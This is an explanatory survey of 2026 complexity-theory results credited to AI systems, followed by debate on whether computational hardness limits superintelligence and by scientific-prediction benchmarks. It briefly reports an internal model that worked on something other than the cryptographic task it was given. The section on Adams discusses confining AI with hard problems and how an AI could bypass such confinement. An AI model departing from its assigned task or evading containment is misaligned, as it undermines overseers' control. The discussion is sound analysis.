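On these assumptions, the new bound beats the 2019 record only when a formula has more than about 10¹⁶⁸ variables. The actual algorithm needs far larger formulas to beat it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's parameter settings to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the bound above tries every assignment whenever the formula has fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the simpler version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. The algorithm is therefore much slower than the one from 1985 on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

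Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan coined the term "galactic algorithm" for methods like this.

### Which problems gain even in theory

The refutation gives subexponential algorithms for some other NP-hard problems. One is vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest people so that every friendship in a network includes at least one of them. A formula that encodes this problem needs little more than one variable per person.

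Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity that the travelling salesman problem gains nothing, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Writing down each city's place in the tour takes about log n bits, so n cities need about n log n variables. Putting that number into the new bound gives an exponent of roughly

n log n × log log n / √log n = n × √log n × log log n,

which is larger than n. The Held-Karp method, at about 2ⁿ, is faster. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected network.

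Subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, has a similar difficulty, because a formula that adds long numbers needs variables for the digits carried at every stage. A separate result in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reduced the number of steps needed to solve subset sum from about 2^(0.5n) to 2^(0.49n). For 100 numbers, that would halve the number of steps if the constant factors were equal.

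Subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than every positive power of n, even n^0.01. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's result doesn't come close to this.

### What can replace ETH

The hardness results that assumed ETH may still be true, but they need to be based on a different assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes an older and weaker conjecture, the satisfiability hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It holds that, for every constant c below 1, no algorithm can solve every formula of length L in 2^(L^c) steps. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n.

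Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results survive with slightly smaller exponents. For a shortest tour of n points in the plane, ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n. The satisfiability hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. Some of the most precise results are lost, because the hypothesis is too weak to separate an exponent of n from one of n log n. This is a much smaller loss than suggested by a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

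The orthogonal vectors problem still has no algorithm that takes n^1.99 steps, but SETH no longer gives a reason to think that none exists.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers on a list of n add up to zero. On the list −7, −2, 3, 4, 9, for example, −7 + 3 + 4 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook method considers each point in turn and checks, for every pair, whether going through that point is shorter, which takes about n³ steps. Theorists conjectured that no method could lower either exponent at all, and used these conjectures to argue that many other problems were hard to speed up.

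*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP conjectures with algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Claude found the main idea. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed this algorithm instead, without human input.

Earlier theorists had shown how to convert both problems into one about triangles. Suppose there are two large groups of n people each, a small third group, and a list of pairs made up of one person from each large group. For each pair, we want to count their shared friends in the small group. These counts are entries in the product of two matrices that record who is friends with whom. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method quickly computes all n² entries by splitting the product into smaller and smaller products, but only the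 entries for the listed pairs are needed. The new algorithm follows only the branches of this process that lead to those entries. Most of the proof shows that the entries share enough branches to save time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with different multiplication formulas and failed.

Theorists designed those conversions as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. The conversions now work as algorithms that speed up dozens of other problems, such as finding the second-shortest route between two places. They don't speed up problems known only to be at least as hard as 3SUM. For example, nobody knows how to decide in n^1.99 steps whether any three of n points in the plane lie on one line.

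In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. The paper extended the algorithm to finding five, seven or any larger odd count of numbers with a given sum, which also refuted the corresponding conjectures.

The new method offers no practical gain for now. Even if both methods had the same constant factors, a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before n^1.9992 was half of n². Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the actual constants "enormous".

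### Unique Games and Max-Cut

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other, as in "B's seat is three places clockwise from A's". If all the constraints can hold together, finding a solution is easy, because one can try each value for one variable and work out the rest. This method fails when a few constraints conflict with the others. Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the constraints can hold from games in which at most 1% can, and likewise for any percentages closer to 100 and 0. OpenAI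 proved this by converting 3-SAT formulas into such games.

Theorists had already shown that the theorem would settle the best possible approximation ratio for Max-Cut, where the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Assigning points by coin flips cuts half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method:

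1. Give each point an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, and choose the arrows to maximise the total of (1 − cos θ)/2 over all links, where θ is the angle between the arrows at the two ends. A computer can do this efficiently. The total is at least the size of the best cut, because any cut corresponds to arrows that all point in one of two opposite directions.
2. Slice the space in half at random through the centre, and group the points by the side their arrows fall on. The slice separates two arrows with probability θ/180°.

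| Angle between arrows | Contribution to the total | Chance of cutting the link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.878 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio is never below about 0.878, so on average the method cuts at least about 87.8% as many links as the best cut. Before 2026, theorists had proved only that guaranteeing more than about 94.1% is NP-hard. Now they know that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction above the Goemans-Williamson ratio unless P = NP.

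The best method for vertex cover is even simpler. It picks any friendship that the chosen people don't yet cover, chooses both friends, and repeats until every friendship is covered. Any solution must include at least one person from each of these pairs, so the result is at most twice the smallest possible size. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

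### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be split into four blocks and multiplied the same way, and repeating this within the blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Theorists use ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach, which is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries.

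*Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind lowered the upper bound on ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, to 2.37117 in August 2026, and that OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide cannot improve on this exponent, because they need at least (n^2.25)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n×n matrices. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the school method. A method that works directly on the bits of the numbers might still do better.

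Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2, and he doubted it only because he saw no strong argument either way. He was even more surprised that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2, since he had expected that to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

### VP and VNP

The separation of VP from VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, concerns two similar formulas. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both have n! terms, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for n = 20. The minus signs allow enough cancellation to compute the determinant in about n³ steps. The theorem shows that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. (The exception is arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same.)

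Aaronson reports that Anthropic proved a lower bound on circuit size of exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This equals n raised to a power that grows like the cube root of log n, so the bound is only slightly more than polynomial. The best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ, and the minimum size could be anywhere between the two.

### How reliable the experts' conjectures were

In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch says he had believed ETH, the 3SUM conjecture, the shortest-paths conjecture and the Unique Games Conjecture, and that only the Unique Games Conjecture was true. The count rises to two out of six if it includes VP ≠ VNP, which most experts correctly expected, and the common but mistaken belief that ω was 2. Matrix multiplication turned out to be harder than many experts thought, while the problems in the other three failed conjectures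 turned out to be easier than conjectured.

Gasarch also published notes from two years earlier on why people believed these conjectures. Many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, but he wished for something like the Cook-Levin theorem, which makes P ≠ NP more plausible by showing that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. By his count, a faster 3SUM algorithm would speed up only 15 to 20 equivalent problems. Most of the evidence was therefore the failed attempts, which came from a fairly small group of researchers.

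The complexity theorist Ryan Williams said years ago in the talk *On the Strong Exponential* that he believed SETH was false, and called this a minority opinion.

Only one in four of the settled conjectures was right, but the share is probably higher among those still open. A single algorithm can refute a hardness conjecture, while a proof must rule out every possible algorithm, so false conjectures tend to be settled first. OpenAI's model also solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, according to Computational Complexity. The refuted conjectures were also unusually precise. The 3SUM conjecture ruled out any exponent below 2, so an n^1.9992 algorithm was enough to refute it. Experts were too confident that the known running times were exactly optimal, but nobody has shown that they were badly wrong about how hard the problems are. Gasarch suggests a weaker conjecture, that 3SUM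 takes at least about n^1.5 steps.

### How little changes in practice

Practical SAT solvers never depended on whether ETH is true, and the new algorithm can't help them on any formula they will ever receive. The algorithm can also count solutions, which could in theory help ordinary computers simulate quantum ones. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that the prospects for quantum computers are probably largely unchanged, and that the new algorithms are unlikely to be practical.

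The proved conjectures don't make any existing program worse. A Max-Cut heuristic that finds nearly optimal cuts in real networks will still find them, although nobody will be able to prove that it always beats an approximation ratio of 0.878 unless P = NP.

Later algorithms based on the same ideas could be more useful. Linear programming had an impractical polynomial-time algorithm in 1979 and a practical one five years later. Researchers simplified the 3SUM algorithm within weeks. But so far, AI's work on cryptography, such as the attack on the HAWK signature scheme, has had more practical effect than its refutations of famous conjectures.

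## Whether computational complexity limits superintelligence

Some writers think computationally hard problems will stop a superintelligence from achieving much more than people do. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam applies this idea to AI research. He is answering Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that the first AI smarter than people might design a still smarter one in less time than its own design had taken. If every later step were shorter again, AI would soon improve almost instantly. Naam thinks this prediction of a "hard takeoff" is almost certainly wrong, because most interesting problems get much harder as they grow. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but they still can't model most molecules exactly.

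Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that some mathematical problems will always be difficult for computers. He concludes that people who find better ways to attack these problems won't run out of work, at least for now. NASA employs far more programmers and mathematicians today than it employed human calculators in the 1960s. But a problem that is hard for every computer is normally hard for people too, so we can't infer from its difficulty who will do the work. In 2026 AI models did some of that work themselves by finding the algorithms that refuted three hardness conjectures.

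### The argument in steps

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern combines these ideas into a single argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse, such as planning routes, proving theorems, training neural networks and playing Go.
2. Such tasks can be solved only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than other agents can.
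4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will change little, and so will all such AIs together.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion would follow, but thinks each of the first five steps is doubtful or false. Neither Naam nor Myhrvold states the whole argument, and Naam's calculation about self-improving AI doesn't depend on most of it.

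### Naam's calculation

Suppose a team of people with a combined intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, and the difficulty of designing a mind of intelligence I is I². The team has then completed a design of difficulty 4. An AI of intelligence J works J times as fast, so with the same time and equipment it can complete a design of difficulty 4J. Its successor has an intelligence of √(4J), or 2√J. Naam gives no formula, but this one reproduces the figures in the post:

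| AI | Intelligence (team = 1) | Gain over the previous AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | |
| Second | 2.83 | 41% |
| Third | 3.36 | 19% |
| Fourth | 3.67 | 9% |
| Fifth | 3.83 | 4% |
| Limit | 4 | |

The series never exceeds an intelligence of 4, twice that of the first AI. If the difficulty is Iᵏ instead of I², the ceiling is 2^(k/(k−1)), which is 8 for k = 1.5 and 2,048 for k = 1.1. An exponential difficulty of 2ᴵ also gives a ceiling of 4, because 2ᴵ and I² hardly differ at such small values.

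The ceiling exists only because each AI gets the same time and the same computers as the original team. With more time, an AI of intelligence J could design one twice as intelligent, but it would need (2J)²/4J = J times as long as the team did. Going from 2 to 4 would take two periods, from 4 to 8 four periods, and from 8 to 16 eight. Progress would slow but never stop. If the AIs also doubled their computing power at each step, every doubling of intelligence would take the same time. Gwern makes this objection too, and quotes a follow-up post in which Naam says the curves leave out new hardware.

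With a difficulty of Iᵏ, the time per doubling is proportional to J^(k−1), so doublings speed up only if k is less than 1. Naam is therefore right that a difficulty of I² would prevent the takeoff Vinge described, unless computing power grew quickly enough to make up for it. But nobody knows what k is. Naam took the square from the fastest approximate methods in chemistry, which scale as N² for a system of size N, and offered it only as an analogy. *The AI explosion might never happen* focuses on the returns to software research. If returns are above a certain threshold, improvements in AI software come faster and faster, and if they are below it, improvements come more and more slowly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds the possibility that self-improving AI merely multiplies the speed of progress. Complexity classes can't determine which of these outcomes to expect,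 so we would need measurements of AI research.

Naam also points to Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores designed better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. The time per doubling stayed roughly constant, so there was no takeoff. But the calculation above predicts that a designer with fixed resources will level off, and Intel did not. A likely reason is that Intel spent more on each generation of chips, and an AI's owners could do the same.

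Gwern notes that what matters is whether improvement ends above the human level, and even with Naam's ceiling it would end far above that level. An AI that reached the ceiling would be four times as intelligent as the whole team that built the first one, and Naam counts tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, as contributors to such a project.

### Gwern's reply to the general argument

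Much of the evidence against the first two steps appears above. The hardness proofs concern exact answers in the worst case, while delivery firms and chip designers need good answers to the instances they have. Gwern adds an example from automated planning, in which a program translated an airport traffic problem into a SAT formula with 1.46 million variables and 141.54 million clauses, and found a plan. People would never attempt some useful tasks, so it doesn't matter how much better than people a machine is at them. For example, Google researchers trained a network to guess where in the world a photograph was taken.

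Gwern answers the third step by pointing out that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in running time while one is thousands of times faster, because it has better code, specialised chips or more computers. How much this helps depends on how steeply the running time grows. For tasks that really do require time that grows as 2ⁿ, the third step is correct, and better hardware helps little. An attacker with a million times more computing power can search for cipher keys only 20 bits longer.

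The fourth step fails in most kinds of competition, because a small advantage can decide who wins. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a great deal by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes. The shipping example assumes the routes still have that much waste. By contrast, Concorde's lower bound shows that no superintelligence could shorten the best known World Tour by more than 0.0471%.

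Small advantages also accumulate, contrary to the fifth step. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 0.94

per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

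The number of AIs could matter more than what each one can do. Producing a human Go champion takes 15 years or more and a search through millions of children, whereas anyone with the right computer can copy a Go program. Gwern argues that millions of human-level AIs would transform society even if none could solve a larger instance of any problem than a person can.

Gwern also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers, so it can't show that people will keep an advantage. He says that robots could defeat humanity with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us, without being able to solve every NP problem quickly. Aaronson adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten such an outcome but wouldn't guarantee it. His point that the limit applies to both humans and machines seems to be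 the strongest objection to the argument for a limit, since a shared limit doesn't determine how large the gap between their abilities could be.

### Objections to Gwern

Gwern concludes that complexity classes "offer little guidance" about what people or AIs can do. Some readers objected that this goes too far, because knowing that sorting takes about n log n steps is good evidence that it is easy, and knowing that exact simulation of quantum systems seems to take exponential time is good evidence that it is hard. The objection is fair, but worst-case classes still mislead in both directions. SAT is NP-complete but often easy in practice, while factoring is probably not NP-hard but is still hard enough to protect RSA keys. The same readers suggested that the average-case difficulty of finding an approximate answer would be a better guide, though theorists know much less about it.

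*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, a forum post, argues that even a superintelligence will struggle with everyday tasks such as seating wedding guests, packing a suitcase and planning errands. Most of its examples are too small to support this claim. The post treats checking whether a three-hour drive with eight stops could be shorter as a problem that takes exponential time, but there are only 40,320 orders in which to visit eight places, and a phone can check them all in well under a second. Commenters added that a language model can recognise the type of problem and run an ordinary solver instead of doing the calculation itself.

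The post's argument about the computation needed for reasoning is stronger. Language models often give better answers when they reason for longer, but each similar improvement can take twice as much computation as the last, and nobody can keep doubling it indefinitely. In the discussion, the post's author mostly agreed with Gwern and described complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances".

### Adams's case for hardness

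Keith Adams (2026), in *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, wants complexity theory to play a larger part in these debates. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, thinks fears about superintelligence depend on a word nobody can define. There are no theorems about intelligence and no way to calculate its limits, and people tend to stop calling a skill intelligent once they know how to program it. Hardness has an exact definition, and a hardness result covers every possible program, however clever its designer. Adams therefore proposes using hard problems to confine AI, much as cryptographers use them to keep out attackers, and expects the hard problems in nature to confine it anyway.

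Adams is right that some limits don't depend on how intelligent the solver is. If the only way to read a message is to try 2¹²⁸ keys, a superintelligence can't read it either. But nobody has proved that any practical cipher is that secure. Adams wrote in April 2026 that serious people mostly weren't worried about AI breaking cryptography, and by July an AI model had found the attack on HAWK. Every day, programs find excellent answers to the three hard problems Adams describes: the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability, and packing a bag with the most valuable items.

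An attacker can also get around a strong cipher by exploiting weaknesses elsewhere in the system. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained encrypted data without solving a hard mathematical problem, such as intercepting computers in the post to install bugs, tapping the private cables between data centres, and taking keys by hacking or legal order. An AI confined by a cipher could look for similar ways around it. Adams admits to having no precise way to turn cryptography into AI safety, and mainly asks that people who want extreme measures, such as banning whole areas of research, base them on something as rigorous as complexity theory. But hardness results can't settle whether such measures are needed, because that depends on how much better AI could be than people at tasks that both can do imperfectly.

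### Training neural networks

Gwern's list of hard tasks includes training neural networks, which is how engineers build AI. Training means choosing a network's weights, the numbers that control how strongly its neurons affect one another, so that it answers a set of examples correctly. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether suitable weights exist is NP-complete even for a network of three neurons. Two each receive all n inputs, and the third combines their outputs. A neuron switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold.

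Their proof starts from another NP-complete problem, which is to split n people into two teams so that no committee on a given list has all its members on the same team. Each input of the network stands for a person, and the training examples are:

| Inputs switched on | Right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One person (an example for each person) | 0 |
| All members of one committee (an example for each committee) | 1 |

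A few extra examples force the third neuron to output 1 only when the other two are both on. Each one-person example must therefore switch off at least one of those two neurons, and we put the person on that neuron's team. Suppose a whole committee were on the first neuron's team. This neuron is on when there is no input, and each member alone lowers its sum enough to switch it off. All the members together lower the sum at least as much, so the network would output 0 for the committee, which is wrong. Weights that fit every example therefore give a valid split, and it is easy to turn any valid split into such weights.

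Yet engineers routinely train far larger networks, such as GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This works partly because engineers can add neurons until the examples are easy to fit, whereas the theorem is about a network with only three. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on thousands of small pictures with random labels, and gradient descent still found weights that fitted every one.

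Those networks had learned nothing that applied to new pictures, because the labels followed no pattern. Fitting the examples is often the easier part of the task, and the result is useful only if the data contain regularities that gradient descent tends to pick up. Theorists have only partly explained why gradient descent does this so well. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow suggests that learned models manage complexity through probability. For instance, a model that can't work out exactly what a person will write next can still learn how likely each word is.

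### The claim that human-like AI is intractable to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, announced a proof that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia must find a program, within a length limit, that picks a human-like behaviour in new situations slightly more often than chance would. The required advantage can be as small as 1/n², or 1 over any other fixed power of n, where n is the length of the situation's description. With 1/n², an advantage of one in a million is enough when n is 1,000. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and the method doesn't have to succeed every time.

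The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. Someone supplies examples of inputs with answers of 0 or 1, and promises that either a small, fast program predicts every answer or no small program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to find out which is true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, it would solve this problem:

1. Run the method on the examples, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours.
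2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise conclude that none does.

Assuming that fast randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems, Hirahara's problem has no fast solution, so Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves unlike people in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They say the same about AI models of single abilities such as language or reasoning.

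The proof's weak point is where its examples come from. In Hirahara's problem they can follow any distribution that a fast program can generate, so the proof rules out only a method that learns all such distributions, and human behaviour is just one of them. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses the same symbol for human behaviour and for an arbitrary distribution. Guerzhoy compares this to calling a particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete. The formula might have only two terms per clause, which would make it easy to solve.

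Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would make it intractable to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. This example isn't decisive on its own, because success on pictures of one size doesn't contradict a theorem about what happens as inputs grow. Guerzhoy's simpler example is learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. This is easy at any size, yet the proof would apply to it equally well.

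Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty because Ingenia has perfect data and a very easy target. Guerzhoy replies that these assumptions make the task easier, but requiring the method to cope with any distribution makes it harder, so the result is not a bound on the difficulty of the real task.

Repairing the proof would require describing human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn. One might start from the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, whose outputs no practical method can predict. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. People need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the training data include the written steps, predicting the output may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, we learn nothing interesting about AI from its failure to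 predict the output. A proof would also have to account for learning methods that suit the task unusually well, just as networks that build up a picture from small patches suit photographs.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider range of arguments, which it sorts by the kind of limit they involve, such as intractability or unlearnability. It argues that even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from proofs, usually because they depend on unresolved questions in cognitive science or ignore average-case complexity.

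Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, so some learning method works on this distribution. But evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers might not find an equally good starting point. Language models are a more direct test. They learn from human writing and predict the next word correctly far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that systems built in practice fail to meet even their theorem's low standard, which is hard to reconcile with how well language models predict text.

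## Predicting which scientific problems a superintelligence could solve

Biologists can look up a predicted shape for almost any natural protein, but they usually still have to do an experiment to learn how a cell responds when they switch off one of its genes. Forecasts about superintelligence often depend on whether a future problem will be more like predicting a protein's shape or predicting a cell's response. Complexity theory seldom settles this, because the obstacle may be missing data or slow experiments rather than the amount of computation. One of the longest-running disputes of this kind is about molecular machines.

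### Designing molecular machines by calculation

In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed microscopic factories that would build things by placing molecules one at a time. Nobody has built one, and it is unclear whether they are possible. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could design them with few or no experiments. In a 2022 version of the argument, the superintelligence first designs proteins that assemble themselves into a simple factory, which then builds better machines from stronger materials. Yudkowsky calls this plan a lower bound, because a superintelligence would probably think of a better one.

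Yudkowsky also thinks that people extract very little of the information in what they observe. In a 2008 story, he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

titotal, the computational physicist who made the band-gap argument, rejects the webcam claim but thinks it hardly matters, since an AI with internet access can look up the laws of physics. The difficulty is in using them. Designing a factory out of proteins means predicting how they interact with one another and with everything around them, which is a much larger task than predicting their shapes. If the factory has to respond to electrical signals, the designer also needs its electrical properties, and physicists can't reliably calculate even the band gap of a simple crystal to within 1%. The errors in one model then feed into the next.

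Some of the information may also be missing from any model, such as the impurities in a particular piece of silicon. titotal's clearest example is a password that is the name of someone's first cat. An AI could study that person's messages forever without finding the password, because the messages have almost nothing to do with the cat.

titotal divides Yudkowsky's full plan into five steps, including the two stages of construction, and asks whether each could succeed within the first few tries with almost no experiments. If one step can't, the plan fails. titotal puts the chance that at least one is infeasible above 99%, while stressing that the judgements about single steps are guesses.

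### How errors compound

If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their separate chances:

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 3% |

If the plan's five steps had an average success chance of 40%, the whole plan would fail about 99% of the time, so titotal's figure is less extreme than it sounds. But this calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and they may not be. Suppose all five rely on the same model of the forces between molecules, and the model has a 50% chance of being good. Each step has a 90% chance of success if the model is good and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but all five succeed about 30% of the time, instead of 3% if they were independent, because the successes tend to occur together.

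A designer can also revise the plan when something goes wrong. If each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success, a designer who gets four independent attempts per step has a 94% chance of getting past a given step and a 72% chance of getting past all five. This works only if the designer notices each failure and the failure doesn't ruin later attempts.

Finally, a designer can choose designs that are easy to predict. If a part works only when some property is within one unit of its target, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, the part works 68% of the time and five such parts all work 15% of the time. If the designer finds a version that tolerates errors of two units, these figures rise to 95% and 79% with the same model. Protein designers already do something similar when they choose stable, regular shapes. However, some parts of a molecular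 factory may have no such tolerant version.

One reader objected to titotal's use of the word "incomputable" because hardness theorems imply little about a single design task. The objection is correct, so the probabilities in the table can't come from complexity theory. Someone would have to estimate them from what engineers know about each step.

The history of engineering gives some support to titotal's view. In an earlier online discussion, a biologist who studied molecular motors pointed out that projects repeatedly run into obstacles that no model included, because nobody knew about them until an experiment failed. Another participant replied that the necessary facts might already be published in some obscure experiment whose relevance no one has noticed, but still put the chance that an AI could work out such machines without new experiments below 10%.

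The strongest reply is that the AI could revise its plan, but anyone who gives this reply concedes much of titotal's argument, which was about plans with almost no experiments. titotal accepts that an AI could make progress by experimenting, but argues that this would take longer and leave more room for mistakes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many experiments a superintelligence would need and how long each would take.

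### What rough models add to experiments

A model can be wrong most of the time and still save nearly all the experiments. Suppose one candidate drug in 100,000 works, and a laboratory can test 1,000. If a model enriches the pool a hundredfold, meaning that one in 1,000 of the candidates it selects works, the laboratory can expect one success:

| | Candidates chosen at random | Candidates chosen with the model |
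|---|---|---|
| Share that work | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected successes in 1,000 tests | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one success | 1% | 63% |
| Tests needed for a 95% chance | About 300,000 | About 3,000 |

The model can be inaccurate and still reduce the number of laboratory tests needed to find a working drug. If 100 of ten million candidates would work, a model that recognises half of them and wrongly passes one in 200 of the rest leaves 50 working drugs among about 50,000 candidates. About 99.9% of the candidates it selects don't work, but the laboratory needs only about a hundredth as many tests for each working drug it finds.

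If someone will test a model's picks, the model's usefulness depends on how much better those picks are than the alternatives, and on whether that advantage holds for candidates unlike those in its training data.

### Predicting how a cell responds to a genetic change

Human cells have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for proteins. Biologists can turn one gene up or down in thousands of cells and count the RNA copies of every other gene, which shows how active each has become. There are about 200 million pairs of genes and many types of cell, so no laboratory could test every combination. Several groups have trained foundation models, large networks that learn from measurements of millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting the results of these experiments.

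*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. In one experiment, the models learned from the effects of turning up 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then predicted the effects of turning up 62 other pairs. The simplest useful baseline combined the effects of the two single genes. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and turning up gene B triples it, this baseline predicts that turning up both will increase it sixfold. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

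The additive baseline can't predict cases where changing two genes together has an effect that their separate effects don't suggest. About 4% of the measured responses were of this kind, but none of the models identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change. For single genes whose changes weren't in the training data, no model consistently predicted the effect better than the average response to all the other changes did.

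*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reported that a simple method beat the leading deep-learning models, and *Systema* found that plain averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held a contest in 2025 in which more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions for one line of human stem cells. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines, and that the winning entries combined deep learning with classical statistics.

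Earlier studies had reported better results partly because of how they measured success. Most genes barely respond to any one change, so a model that predicts an unchanged cell gets nearly everything right. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity exceeded 0.95 on most datasets and was highest for the changes that affected the cell least. When scored only on differences from an untreated cell, the methods did better on changes with large effects. No method transferred consistently from one type of cell to another.

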